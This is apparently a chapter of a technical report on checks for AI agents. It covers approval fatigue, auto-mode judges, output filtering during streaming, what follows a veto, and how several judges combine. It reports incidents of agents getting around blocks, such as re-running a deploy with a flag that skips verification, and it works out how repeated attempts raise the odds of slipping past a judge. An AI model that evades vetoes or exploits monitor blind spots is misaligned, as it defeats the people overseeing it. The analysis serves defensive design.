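A tester reviewing the commands that auto mode allowed would have caught six more, raising the total caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. Testers refused 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but 5% of those it allowed, so the ones it allowed were apparently harder for people to catch too.

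With more than a thousand testers, chance can't explain the gap. It is much less certain that the gap carries over to ordinary work. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and had no project of their own to lose, so they had less reason to read a prompt carefully than someone whose database is at stake. The comparison also left out acceptable commands, so a judge that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The commands were clearly dangerous, while overeager actions in real work often look like sensible problem-solving.

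People did much better in a second experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), participants supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions. Those who had to decide on each action refused 142 of 238 that overstepped the agent's authority. That is 60%, more than four times the share refused in Anthropic's study.

The studies' designs probably explain much of the difference. Yan's participants knew their task was to supervise the agent, and each encountered seven such actions in a short session. Anthropic's testers were busy coding and encountered one, sometimes after dozens of harmless prompts. Ordinary use of a coding agent is closer to Anthropic's test, though with more at stake. Neither 13.6% nor 60% is therefore a general rate at which people catch dangerous commands.

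### Approval fatigue

In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's refusal rate stayed flat. The testers with the longest sessions may have differed from the others, but the decline is what one would expect if people stop reading the prompts.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a guard that asks a person to approve five actions with one that asks hundreds of times. By the three-hundredth prompt, the person approves out of habit, so the guard with more human oversight can be less safe. On this view, a reviewer's attention is limited, and an operator should reserve it for the few decisions that matter most.

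As evidence of fatigue, Anthropic also cites users' approval of 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in its March account. A high approval rate doesn't by itself show fatigue, because if only one call in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfectly attentive person would approve 99.9%. OpenAI's 99.1% is little evidence of safety for the same reason. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents, which suggests that they read some dialogs closely, but a plan also contains more to disagree with than a single command.

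Surveys and incident reports support the idea of fatigue more directly:

- Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes, 61% often approve at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices did so more often than others, so awareness alone doesn't seem to help.
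- Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, studied 290 reports of incidents. Human review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched to automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. (Some reports fall under both.) A prompt for `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains.

The survey relies on volunteers describing their own habits, and incident reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so neither source shows how often users approve harmful actions.

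Users' approval fatigue can also mislead judge models. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners, surveyed another 115 and concluded that permission systems shouldn't treat repeated approvals as stable preferences. A user may have clicked "allow" ten times just to get on with the work, so a judge that takes an earlier approval as consent to a similar action may be relying on a choice the user never really considered.

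### Flagged sessions from real use

Anthropic's other comparison uses real work, which avoids the main weakness of the experiment. From May to June 2026, Anthropic collected sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. The agent caused serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

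These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on what gets flagged. Suppose manual mode and auto mode have the same number of sessions, and 63 in each mode end in serious harm. The safety systems flag 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto-mode sessions, including all the harmful ones. They might flag more in auto mode because a blocked attempt also looks suspicious. The rates are then 6.3% and 2.4%, although both modes are equally harmful. The bias could also run the other way and hide part of auto mode's advantage. There is no way to tell without knowing what share of all sessions the systems flagged in each mode.

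Users also chose their own mode, so people who turned on auto mode in the spring may have had different projects or more experience than those who stayed with manual approval. A model did the grading, and its mistakes about what a user had requested could affect the two groups differently, especially since auto mode's judge also tends to make mistakes about consent.

So the comparison fits with auto mode being safer, but adds little to the evidence from the experiment. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, accepted in August that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he noted the 11% that it missed and asked for more independent confirmation, which seems reasonable given that Anthropic designed these comparisons and sells the product that did well in them.

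Without a judge, many users wouldn't review an agent's actions carefully. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. About half of active command-line users have written a rule that allows some shell commands, and most of these rules cover interpreters such as `python`. A judge that misses one overeager action in six is a large improvement on no check at all.

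Anthropic concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully, and still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. That advice is hard to reconcile with the paid testers' catch rate of 13.6%, unless the user, unlike the testers, gets only a few requests and has a stake in the answer.

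## Checking and rewriting the reply before the user sees it

A post-response check has more options than a pre-action check, because software can change a reply before releasing it, while a tool call either runs or doesn't. However, a complete check has to wait for the complete reply, and users expect text to appear while the model is still writing it.

### Five ways to handle a flagged reply

Suppose a customer asks a shop's support agent where order 4417 is and whether she can have her $140 back. The agent has opened another customer's record by mistake, and company policy limits refunds to $100. It drafts this reply: "Your parcel arrived at 12 Hill Street on Monday. I'll refund the full $140 today."

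A check flags both sentences, and the harness can respond in five ways.

| Response | What the customer reads | What is still wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Release it with a warning | The draft, plus "This reply may contain errors" | She has a stranger's address and a promise that breaks the policy |
| Remove the flagged passages (redaction) | "Your parcel arrived on Monday." | The date also comes from the wrong record |
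| Replace it with a refusal | "Sorry, I can't help with that." | Her reasonable question has no answer |
| Send it back to the agent with a criticism | "Your parcel is still in transit. I can't refund $140, so I've passed your request to a colleague." | Perhaps nothing, but she has waited longer |
| Have a second model rewrite it | "I'm looking into your parcel. A colleague will contact you about the refund." | Nobody is looking into it, and no colleague knows |

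Adding a warning to a reply helps when the reader can allow for the problem, such as an uncertain estimate. It does not help when the reply discloses private information, such as someone's address, because the harm happens as soon as the user reads it.

Redaction works best on text with a recognisable format. For example, the developer documentation of OneTrust, a privacy software company, shows a US phone number being replaced with asterisks. But such a filter can't tell whose data it has detected, so an address filter would mask the customer's own address as readily as the stranger's. To distinguish them, the check needs the customer's record, just as the rule against second refunds needed the payment records.

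The last two rows differ because the agent has tools. It can open the correct record and create a ticket for a colleague, while a second model that receives only the draft and the policy has to rewrite the reply without any information they lack. The second model has the advantage of not starting from the history that led the agent to the mistake.

### Critique and revision, in training and on live replies

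The practice of returning a reply with a criticism comes from Constitutional AI, a training method that Anthropic introduced in 2022. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) describes its main steps:

1. Developers give a model prompts that are likely to draw harmful replies.
2. The model criticises its own reply against a principle from the constitution.
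3. The model revises the reply to fix what the criticism found.
4. The developers fine-tune the model on the revised replies.
5. The model then writes pairs of replies, a feedback model picks the one that follows the constitution better, and reinforcement learning uses those preferences.

The text from steps 2 and 3 is used to change how the model behaves, and no user reads it or waits for it. A poor revision is therefore just one bad training example among many.

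When a model revises a live reply, the user has to wait for the revision. The revision doesn't change the model's weights, so the model can make the same mistake with the next customer and need the same correction. Most live replies need no revision, unlike replies to prompts that developers chose to provoke harm, and an unnecessary revision can make a good answer worse.

Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reflect*, avoid most unnecessary revisions by having the model score its draft first. The model writes a reply with the whole constitution in its prompt, then rates the reply from 1 to 5 on each principle. It goes on to critique and revision only if the lowest score falls below a threshold τ, which was 3 in the experiments:

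revise if min(s₁, …, sₙ) < τ

Suppose the support agent's draft leaks an address, so it scores 1 on privacy and 5 on four other principles. Its average is 4.2, but the model still revises it because a high score for politeness can't make up for a low one for privacy.

The weakness is that the model rates its own draft using only the constitution, the user's request and the draft itself. If none of these shows whose address the draft contains, the draft can score 5 on privacy.

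*Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) asks the model only to decide between KEEP and REVISE, and forbids it to rewrite anything at that step. If the answer is REVISE, a second prompt asks for the draft's strengths and weaknesses and tells the model to avoid "over-correcting".

With either gate, a reply takes two model calls, plus a third if the reply fails the check. If 5% of replies fail, the average is 2.05 calls, compared with 3 if the model scores and revises every reply. But the user has to wait for the second call even when the draft is fine.

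### How much harm revision removes, and at what cost

In *Statutory AI*, Delage, Canu and colleagues (2026) tested live revision on 1,000 adversarial prompts. Their method uses criminal law as the constitution. A classifier sorts each prompt by theme, such as fraud or disclosure of confidential information. The model then criticises its reply against the legal articles for that theme and revises it once. They compared this with four rounds of critique and revision in the style of the 2022 method. GPT-5 judged which replies were harmful.

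| Model | Harmful at first | After four rounds, general principles | After one round, legal articles | Seconds per prompt (four rounds / one round) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.3% | 14.5% | 3.6% | 101 / 44 |
| Mistral 7B | 80.6% | 29.5% | 21.8% | 71 / 32 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 57.3% | 14.9% | 5.0% | 151 / 48 |

Revision clearly removed most of the harmful replies. It is less clear that the law caused the difference between the methods, because the legal version also used a classifier to pick the relevant articles and a much stricter instruction for the revision. A shop could copy the selection step by adding only its privacy and refund rules to the critique of the reply about order 4417.

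The measured rate of harmful replies after revision also depends on the judge. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the second judge, rated 9.4% of Gemini's own revised replies harmful under the legal method, while GPT-5 rated 3.6% harmful.

The study says little about helpfulness. The judges gave each method a score that was supposed to fall if a reply became much less useful, but in all six comparisons, and for both judges, the score is exactly 100% minus the share of harmful replies. It therefore adds no information. The test also had no ordinary requests, so it can't show how often revision would damage a good answer. (In early trials, some revisions came out so strict that they were almost rude, and Delage and colleagues added an instruction to be empathetic.)

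Bell and colleagues report that their method greatly reduced rare but serious violations without significantly affecting results on GSM8K and MMLU, which test mathematics and general knowledge. Exam answers seldom break a principle about values, though, so the revision step may rarely have run on these tests. The method used two to five times fewer tokens than simple adaptations of other self-correction methods. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, however, describes a loss of helpfulness in exchange for less harm when Constitutional AI is used as a training method.

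*How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?* (2025) found that small models can fail at either step. Gemma-2 and Qwen-2.5 often missed the harm in their own replies, and some critiques suggested ways to improve the harmful content. Llama-3.1 often found the problem but only added a warning and left the harmful text in place. In the support example, a revision like that would match the first row of the table.

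Even the faster method in Delage and colleagues' test took 32 to 48 seconds per prompt. Other hardware would change those times, but support chat users wouldn't accept such a delay on every reply if most replies needed no revision. A quick check that decides which replies to revise is therefore close to essential.

### Text that has already reached the screen

Chat software usually streams a reply, sending each piece of text as the model writes it. In a comparison of 20 requests to GPT-4o, NVIDIA's *Working with Streaming Output* reports an average wait of 0.55 seconds for the first text with streaming and 3.68 seconds without it. However, the streaming setup sent text before checking it, which accounts for part of the difference.

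NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for adding checks to language-model applications, lets a developer choose when to check a stream. By default, it checks 200 tokens at a time and includes the last 50 tokens of the previous piece for context, according to NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration*. Suppose the reply about order 4417 is 450 tokens long and the stranger's address appears at token 230.

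| Method | What the customer has received when the check finds the address | What the harness can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Buffer the whole reply | Nothing | Redact, refuse or revise |
| Check each piece, then send it | The first 200 tokens | Stop, or change what follows |
| Send each piece, then check it | The first 400 tokens, including the address | Stop, and try to withdraw text she may have read |

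NeMo does the last of these by default, through a setting called `stream_first`. When a check fails, the stream ends with an error message, but the user has already received the offending piece. Setting `stream_first` to false gives the behavior in the middle row. If a developer requests a stream from an application that has output checks but hasn't enabled them for streaming, the call fails with an error instead of silently skipping the checks.

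Checking the reply in pieces can also miss a violation spread across them. If the agent offers "$100 today" at token 20 and "the other $40 tomorrow" at token 390, neither piece breaks the $100 limit. The 50-token overlap helps with an address split between two pieces, but not with two sentences this far apart.

In OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, an output check receives the agent's final output, according to OpenAI's *Guardrails*. If the check fails, the SDK raises an error and halts the run, so the developer has to write any refusal or revision that follows. When several agents work in a chain, the check runs only for the one that produces the final output. OpenAI also has a separate Guardrails library, which holds the reply back until every check has finished unless the developer turns on streaming. With streaming on, the checks run alongside the stream, and OpenAI's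 *Streaming vs Blocking* warns that "violative content may briefly appear". As tianpan.co's *The Streaming Rollback Problem* (2026) points out, a user can read a leaked phone number or take a screenshot in that time.

Other products do less when a reply streams. Portkey's *Handle streaming output guardrails for client-side decisions* explains that its gateway checks a streamed reply only after the stream has finished, then reports the result without blocking anything. Help Net Security reports that Google's judge for tool calls doesn't evaluate streamed model responses at all. A developer who turns on streaming to make an agent feel faster could therefore lose the ability to veto its tool calls as well as its replies.

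### Judging a reply before it is finished

A check that runs on an unfinished reply must be trained for it, because a fragment such as "The parcel went to" is not yet safe or unsafe. Many moderation models were trained only on complete replies, so they classify a fragment as if it were the whole reply. To address this, *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) introduces a training set of 29,000 exchanges with labels on individual tokens. *SentGuard* (2026) argues that single tokens carry too little meaning for stable verdicts, and checks whole sentences instead. A small buffer holds each sentence until it passes, while the model writes the next one.

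Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, train a check to forecast where a reply is going. To make the training data, they cut replies off at many points and had four models continue each fragment four times. A guard classifier scored the 16 completed replies from 0 to 1, and the average became the fragment's risk:

risk(fragment) = (score₁ + … + score₁₆) / 16

StreamGuard scores an unfinished reply by the risk that its continuation will be harmful. The words "To build a bomb, first you must" contain no instructions yet, but they get a high score because most continuations would. In use, StreamGuard estimates this risk directly, without generating any continuations.

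StreamGuard flagged 92.6% of 813 unsafe replies in time, meaning by the end of the first unsafe sentence. It flagged 2.5% too late and missed 4.9%. For the streaming version of Qwen3Guard, which looks for the point where a reply has already become unsafe, the figures were 89.9%, 2.2% and 7.9%. Even when the flag came in time, a user could already have read most of the unsafe sentence unless a buffer held it back. In 91% of the replies, the first sentence was already unsafe, so the test provides little evidence about violations that come late in a long answer.

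Checking a reply as it streams is still somewhat less accurate than checking the complete reply. Across six benchmarks, the version of Qwen3Guard that reads complete replies averaged an F1 of 83.6, compared with 80.4 for its streaming version and 81.9 for StreamGuard. Forecasting is also unlikely to help with the stranger's address, because a sentence that begins "Your parcel arrived at" nearly always ends harmlessly, and the risk depends on a single fact in the customer's record.

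### Uber's output check

Uber's Persona Guardrail, introduced in the section on classifiers, checks the complete reply before the customer receives it. The same model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, checks both requests and replies. It reads a list of what the agent may do and answers with one token, allow or block. In load tests of 5 to 50 requests per second, 90% of calls took about 61 milliseconds or less, excluding network time. Most of the delay therefore comes from holding the reply until the agent has finished it.

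Pal and colleagues built a benchmark of 2,180 messages around four imaginary agents that handle email and calendars, Slack, banking, and travel. About 800 of the messages are agent replies, including confirmations of forbidden actions and irrelevant poems or opinions. The main comparison used 2,000 messages and changed only the description of the agent's job.

| Description given to the model | Attacks caught | Out-of-scope messages caught | Acceptable messages blocked |
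|---|---|---|---|
| General description | 92.6% | 57.3% | 3.7% |
| List of allowed purposes | 96.8% | 83.3% | 3.7% |
| The same list after one revision | 97.0% | 93.5% | 3.6% |
| List of forbidden purposes only | 87.2% | 14.5% | 8.7% |
| Both kinds of list | 99.2% | 96.8% | 8.2% |

A list of allowed purposes helps most with harmless messages that fall outside the agent's job. A list of forbidden purposes misses most of these because nobody can list them all in advance. The researchers revised the allowed list after studying its mistakes on this benchmark, which could have inflated the result. When they repeated the process and tested the revised list on held-out messages, accuracy was still 96.0%.

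Uber reports that in production the system wrongly blocks fewer than 1% of acceptable messages and lets through fewer than 2% of unacceptable ones, but doesn't give the number of cases. These rates pool requests and replies, so they don't show how well the output check works by itself.

The check would probably miss the stranger's address in the reply about order 4417, because support agents are supposed to discuss parcels and refunds, and the model gets the lists and the reply but not the customer's record. It could catch the $140 if the lists mentioned the $100 limit. It would then block the whole reply, because it can't redact or revise.

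### When the rewritten reply hides an action

An output check runs after the agent's tools have run. If the agent has paid the $140, changing the reply won't bring the money back. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* therefore advises developers to put checks next to the tool that causes the side effect, rather than rely only on checks of the agent's input or output.

A rewrite can make an accurate reply misleading. Suppose an agent has already refunded a customer $140, and its draft reads "I've refunded the full $140." A check for promises above $100 flags the draft, and a second model changes it to "I can only refund up to $100." The new reply complies with the policy, but the customer doesn't know that the full $140 is on its way. If the company reviews only the released replies, it won't find out that its agent broke the limit.

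To prevent this, the harness can compare any statement about a completed action with its record of tool calls before it allows a rewrite. If the record shows a forbidden payment, the reply should still mention it, and a member of staff needs to know. If the record shows no payment, the statement is false and the agent can correct it. A second model that receives only the draft and the policy can't distinguish these cases.

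The system can also tell the user that a check intervened. According to Google Cloud, when Google's judge blocks a tool call, it returns a plain-language reason so that the agent can explain the block to the user. An output check could add a similar sentence, such as "I removed an address that doesn't belong to your account", although that would reveal that the agent had opened someone else's record. The company may prefer not to disclose this, but the other customer has a fair claim to know.

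The harness also has to decide whether the original or the rewritten reply goes into the agent's history. If only the text on the screen changes, as with Claude Code's `MessageDisplay` hook, the customer might write "So I'm getting $100?" to an agent whose history still contains a promise of $140. If the rewritten reply goes into the history, the conversation stays consistent, but the agent loses its own account of what it did and has to rely on the tool record.

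## What follows a veto, and how several checks are combined

A vetoed tool call leaves the agent with an unfinished task. The harness could end the session there, but checks make too many mistakes for that. At auto mode's measured false positive rate of 0.4%, a session in which the judge reviews 500 acceptable actions has two mistaken vetoes on average. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is

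1 − 0.996^500 ≈ 87%

If a single veto ended the session, most long sessions would end early because of a mistaken veto. Anthropic instead has Claude Code return the veto to the model as the result of the call, so a mistaken veto usually leads to only one retry. Codex also lets its agent continue after a veto. Trębacz and colleagues report that in OpenAI's internal use, the agent found an acceptable solution after more than half of denials. They don't report how many of those denials were correct.

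### What a reason adds to a refusal

Suppose an agent proposes a refund of $140 and learns only that the call did not run. It can't tell whether the problem was the amount, the order or a missing approval, so it may send the same call again. Sankar and colleagues measured how much an explanation helps by comparing two versions of LeanGuard. In one, the denial message stated only that the call had not run. In the other, it also included the failed rule and a hint, such as to ask the customer to confirm an exchange.

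| τ²-bench, five models together | Bare denial | Denial with rule and hint |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked calls | 983 | 719 |
| Different actions denied | 620 | 526 |
| Denied actions later carried out correctly | 34 (5.5%) | 48 (9.1%) |

The last row counts actions that the agent carried out after meeting the missing requirement. Most denied actions never ran in either version, and many shouldn't have. For example, no extra step makes it acceptable to cancel a non-refundable ticket. The 9.1% is not comparable with OpenAI's "more than half" because OpenAI's figure also includes cases where the agent found a different solution.

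### Getting the same result another way

An agent may also try to get around a refusal. In one incident from Anthropic's log, a deployment command failed a preliminary check, and the agent ran it again with a flag that skips verification. In another incident Anthropic describes, an upload to an internal drive failed, and the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, but auto mode blocked the attempt.

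Both vendors therefore send an instruction along with the denial. Claude Code tells the agent to look for a safer path and not to try to get around the block. OpenAI tells Codex not to pursue the same outcome through a workaround or indirect execution. The agent may continue only with a materially safer alternative; otherwise it must stop and ask the user. For example, if a check vetoes deleting old branches from a server, the agent could list the branches and ask which ones to delete. Deleting them through the code host's web interface would be a workaround.

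This instruction is only text, and the model may not follow it. Repeated attempts are dangerous because each one gives the judge another chance to make a mistake. If a judge misses 17% of dangerous actions and its errors are independent, an agent that tries three versions of a forbidden action gets one through with a probability of

1 − 0.83³ ≈ 43%

The real figure is probably lower when the versions are nearly identical, because the judge tends to repeat its verdict. It could be higher if the agent uses the reason for each denial to make the next attempt look more acceptable.

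### When the harness stops the agent

Both products therefore stop the agent after too many denials.

| | Auto mode | Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Denials in a row | 3 | 3 |
| Longer count | 20 in the session | 10 in the last 50 reviews of the same turn |
| What happens next | A person takes over the approvals | Codex aborts the turn and shows a warning |

A turn is everything the agent does in response to one message from the user. When Claude Code runs unattended, nobody can take over the approvals, so it ends the process and may leave a job half done.

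If errors are independent and a check mistakenly vetoes 0.4% of acceptable calls, the chance of it vetoing three acceptable calls in a row is about one in 16 million. But the agent may retry a harmless command and get the same mistaken veto each time, so the limit can also stop a harmless session.

The longer counts work differently. Auto mode's total never falls, so mistaken vetoes will bring even an agent that never proposes anything dangerous to the limit of 20 denials, after about 5,000 reviewed actions on average. Auto-review's limit is ten denials in the last 50 reviews, which mistaken vetoes alone are unlikely to produce. But an agent that is denied once in every six reviews never has more than nine denials in the last 50. Auto-review would let it continue until the turn ends, while auto mode would stop it after about 120 reviewed actions. Auto-review's rule is better suited to long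 jobs, and auto mode's is better at catching an agent that keeps proposing dangerous actions at a slow rate.

### When the user disagrees

Sometimes the user wants the vetoed action to go ahead. Codex offers the one-retry approval described earlier for up to ten recent denials in each conversation.

In Claude Code, a hook that runs after a denial in auto mode can tell the model that it may try again, but Anthropic notes that this doesn't reverse the denial. To get past one of auto mode's hard rules, users have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. This is inconvenient, but instructions planted in a web page can't do either for them.

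### Repairing a denied call

Software can also look for an acceptable version of a denied call itself. Sankar and colleagues built such a search for LeanGuard. Suppose an account has spent 60 units of a budget of 100, and the agent proposes spending another 70. The search tries a finite list of edited calls and could return one that spends 40, provided the task allows a smaller amount. It looks for new arguments x′ that meet two conditions:

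EditOK(x, x′) and D(x′) = allow

Here x is the original arguments, D is the policy's decision, and EditOK defines which changes preserve what the user wanted. The search returns an edit only with a proof that the policy permits it.

The researchers ran the search on 1,613 recorded denials. Only 252 of these came from a wrong argument value, and the search found a permitted edit for 88 of them (35%), in a median time of 2 milliseconds. The other denied calls either lacked something an edit can't provide, such as the customer's approval or an earlier step, or shouldn't have been made at all.

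Of the 88 repairs, 64 sent a refund to the original payment method. The proof shows that the policy permits this, but a customer who asked for the money on a gift card may not want the refund sent there. Whether a repair matches what the customer wants depends on EditOK, which people have to write.

The agents never received these repairs, because LeanGuard does not yet run the search during a session. In 22 cases the agent later made the repaired call on its own, and the task succeeded in 16 of them, compared with 7 of the other 66. The difference is encouraging, but the agents that found the repair may have had easier tasks. In live use, a repaired call would still have to pass the ordinary check, since the account might have changed in the meantime.

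### When the check itself fails

When a check crashes, times out or returns something the harness can't interpret, the harness either lets the action through (failing open) or stops it (failing closed).

Scripts attached to Claude Code's `PreToolUse` hook normally fail open. Since version 2.1.295, an operator can change this with the setting `onFailure: "block"`. The table follows Anthropic's documentation.

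| What goes wrong | Default | With `onFailure: "block"` |
|---|---|---|
| The path is mistyped, so the script never starts | Call continues | Call blocked |
| The script crashes with exit code 1 and no verdict | Call continues | Call blocked |
| The script reaches its time limit (ten minutes by default) | Call continues | Call blocked |
| The script prints malformed JSON | Call continues | Call blocked |
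| Another line of text appears before a valid *deny* | Call continues | Call continues |

The exit code is a number that a program reports when it ends. By convention, 1 means failure on Unix systems, but Claude Code reserves 2 for a veto. A policy script that detects a violation and exits with 1, without printing a verdict, therefore lets the call continue.

The problem in the last row is the easiest to miss. If a shell's start-up file prints a greeting before the script prints its verdict, Claude Code reads the whole output as plain text and ignores the *deny*. `onFailure` doesn't help, because plain text doesn't count as a failure. A script can avoid the problem by exiting with code 2, which blocks the call whatever the script prints.

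"Call continues" means the call goes on to the normal permission flow, where a rule, a person or auto mode's judge may still stop it. The remaining protection depends on the permission mode. If the user has turned off permission prompts, most calls would run, but Anthropic keeps deny rules active, and no hook can approve an `rm` command aimed at certain critical folders.

Other parts of Claude Code behave differently when they fail:

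- Auto mode blocks the action if its judge is unavailable or the harness can't parse the answer.
- A hook that a developer writes as a callback in Anthropic's Agent SDK blocks the tool call if it times out.
- A hook that calls a tool on an MCP server lets the action continue if the server isn't connected, and `onFailure` isn't available for this type.
- On Windows computers without Git Bash, a failed script can block the call by default.

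The same script can therefore fail open on one computer and closed on another. An operator who depends on a script should set `onFailure` explicitly and test it, for instance by removing the script and asking the agent to run `ls`. OpenAI's documentation for Codex says the agent is told that a timeout doesn't prove an action unsafe, but it doesn't say whether the action then runs.

When a check fails closed, a software fault can block a call. LeanGuard denies a call when it can't get the data it needs. It stopped 1,702 calls on τ²-bench, 72 of them (about 4%) because of faults in the software that supplies this data.

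A simple comparison helps with the choice. Let p be the share of calls that are dangerous, H the average harm from a dangerous call and C the cost of stopping an acceptable one. Failing closed is better if

p × H > (1 − p) × C

If one call in 1,000 is dangerous, blocking calls when a check fails ("failing closed") is better only if the harm from allowing a dangerous call (H) is more than 999 times the harm from stopping a safe one (C). This is easily true for an agent that can make large payments, where a stopped call only means a short wait, but not for a check that enforces code style. The choice is harder in a long outage, because failing closed stops every call and each delay may do more harm. If attackers can make a check time out, for example with an enormous input, dangerous calls will be more common when the check fails, which favors failing closed. Passing the call to a person is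 often the best solution for consequential actions, as long as someone is available and there aren't too many calls.

A `Stop` hook sends the agent back to work when it blocks. If a broken `Stop` hook failed closed, the agent would have to keep working until it satisfied a hook it can't repair, so Anthropic gives `onFailure` no effect on `Stop` hooks.

### Which verdict takes precedence

When several `PreToolUse` hooks apply to one call, Claude Code runs them in parallel and uses the strictest verdict, regardless of which hook finishes first. From strictest to least strict, the verdicts are *deny*, *defer*, *ask* and *allow*. A hook's *ask* normally sends the call to a person even in auto mode, so the judge can't approve it.

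A common arrangement runs rules that need little compute first and sends unclear cases to a judge model. Temporal, which makes software for running multi-step programs reliably, reverses this order in *Post-LLM guardrail with hard-rule overrides*, an example that moderates messages from users. The judge classifies "Contact me at john.doe@example.com for a special deal" as safe. A fixed rule then finds the email address and changes the verdict to *block*. The rules can only make a verdict stricter, and the record keeps the judge's original reasoning.

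Either the rules or the judge can block the message, so the order doesn't affect the final verdict. Running the rules first avoids calling the judge on messages that a rule blocks. Running them last shows how often the judge allows something the rules forbid, which helps an operator find weaknesses in the judge.

The order of the checks matters a lot if an early check can approve calls as well as veto them, because an approved call skips the later checks. This is why auto mode suspends broad allow rules.

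A check can also change a call that another check has already approved. If a hook rewrites a command's arguments after auto mode's judge has approved the command, Claude Code can deny the new version because the approval covers only the old one. In sessions where Claude Code explains the reason for the denial, the agent can resubmit the changed call for review. If the agent repeats the new version exactly in its next response, Claude Code drops any further rewrite, so the call that runs is the one the judge reviewed.

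One check can also supply information to another. Auto mode's judge doesn't receive tool results, but a hook that runs after a tool can attach a short note for the judge, such as "This query ran against the staging database, not production." In the "cancel my job" example, a hook could report that the cluster listed only one job under the user's name. The judge treats notes from ordinary hooks as unverified, and Anthropic warns developers not to copy untrusted tool output into the notes, since that would expose the judge to planted instructions again.

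### The arithmetic of two judges

Suppose one judge misses 10% of dangerous actions and blocks 1% of acceptable ones, while another misses 17% and blocks 0.4%. The 10% is roughly OpenAI's result on synthetic overeager actions, the 17% is Anthropic's result on real ones, and the 1% is invented. An operator can let either judge veto an action alone or require both to vote for a veto.

| Arrangement | Dangerous actions missed, if errors are independent | Possible range | Acceptable actions blocked, if errors are independent | Possible range |
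|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either judge can veto | 1.7% | 0–10% | 1.4% | 1–1.4% |
| Both must vote for a veto | 25.3% | 17–27% | 0.004% | 0–0.4% |

In the first arrangement, a dangerous action gets through only if both judges miss it. The 1.7% is 10% times 17%, but this multiplication is valid only if the second judge does no worse on the actions that the first one missed. In general:

combined miss rate = first judge's miss rate × share of those misses that the second judge also misses

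If the first judge misses 10% of the tool calls and replies it should veto, and the second judge misses half of those, the combined miss rate is 5%. If the second judge misses all of them, the rate stays at 10%, and the second judge only adds cost and mistaken vetoes.

Over 500 acceptable actions, the judge with the 0.4% rate makes two mistaken vetoes on average, and the pair makes about seven. Each added check that can veto by itself increases this number unless it only repeats mistakes the others already make. With more mistaken vetoes, the stopping rules also end more harmless sessions.

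Blocking an action only when both judges veto it reduces mistaken vetoes, but it lets through at least as many dangerous actions as the judge that misses more would alone. Auto mode combines its two stages this way, so adding the reasoning stage raised the miss rate.

### Whether checks miss the same cases

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has reported how often two different judge models miss the same dangerous actions. Some overlap is likely because two judges that read the same record lack the same facts, and both may interpret "clean up the PR" as consent to a force-push.

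The closest evidence is a comparison of two versions of auto mode's judge. Anthropic had Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, insert synthetic attacks into records of coding sessions. Anthropic then improved the judge, mainly by giving it more information about the environment. Among attacks Anthropic had never had access to, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

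The new version of the judge missed about 50% of the attacks that had defeated the old one, but only 2% of the rest. Across all the attacks, the old version missed 12% and the new one missed 7%. If their errors were independent, the two together would miss about 0.8%. If the new version misses half of what the old one misses, the two together would miss about 6%, hardly better than the new version alone. This is a rough estimate, since the overlap comes from only part of the attacks. Two versions of one judge also probably share more weaknesses than judges from different companies would.

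A person and a judge can also make the same errors, though the measured overlap is smaller. In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, 110 dangerous commands got past both the tester and auto mode, compared with about 100 expected if their errors had been independent. The difference is modest but unlikely to be due to chance.

An operator who wants a second check should therefore choose one that uses different evidence. A rule that compares a refund with the payment record can catch an error that any number of judges reading only the conversation would miss. Checks with different training may also complement each other, as Llama Guard 3 and StepGuard did. The operator can measure the benefit by running both checks on the same labelled cases and counting the dangerous actions that get past both.

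## Actions that no check sees, and harm spread over several steps

The error rates reported so far describe only actions that reach a check. An action that doesn't reach one goes ahead, however accurate the check is. The share of unacceptable actions that a system stops is therefore a product:

share stopped = coverage × recall

Here, coverage is the share of unacceptable actions that reach the check, and recall is the share of those that the check blocks. In Ji and colleagues' test of auto mode, the agent attempted 142 unauthorised actions, of which 91 (64%) reached the judge. The judge blocked 27 of those 91 (30%), so auto mode stopped 19% of all the unauthorised actions. A perfect judge would have stopped only 64%, because the other 51 actions were edits to project files, which auto mode does not send to the judge.

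### How coverage depends on where a check runs

In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari (2026) measured coverage separately from accuracy. They identified 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect, such as a request to a tool server over the network or a command that the harness runs in a new process. They then compared eight setups. One has no check, three have a gateway between the harness and its tool servers, three have a check inside the harness, and one has a check in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which opens files and network connections for every program.

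| Placement | Paths covered (of 15) | What the check can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 0 | Nothing |
| Gateway for network tool servers (two versions) | 1 | Contents of the requests |
| Gateway for all tool servers | 3 | Contents of the requests |
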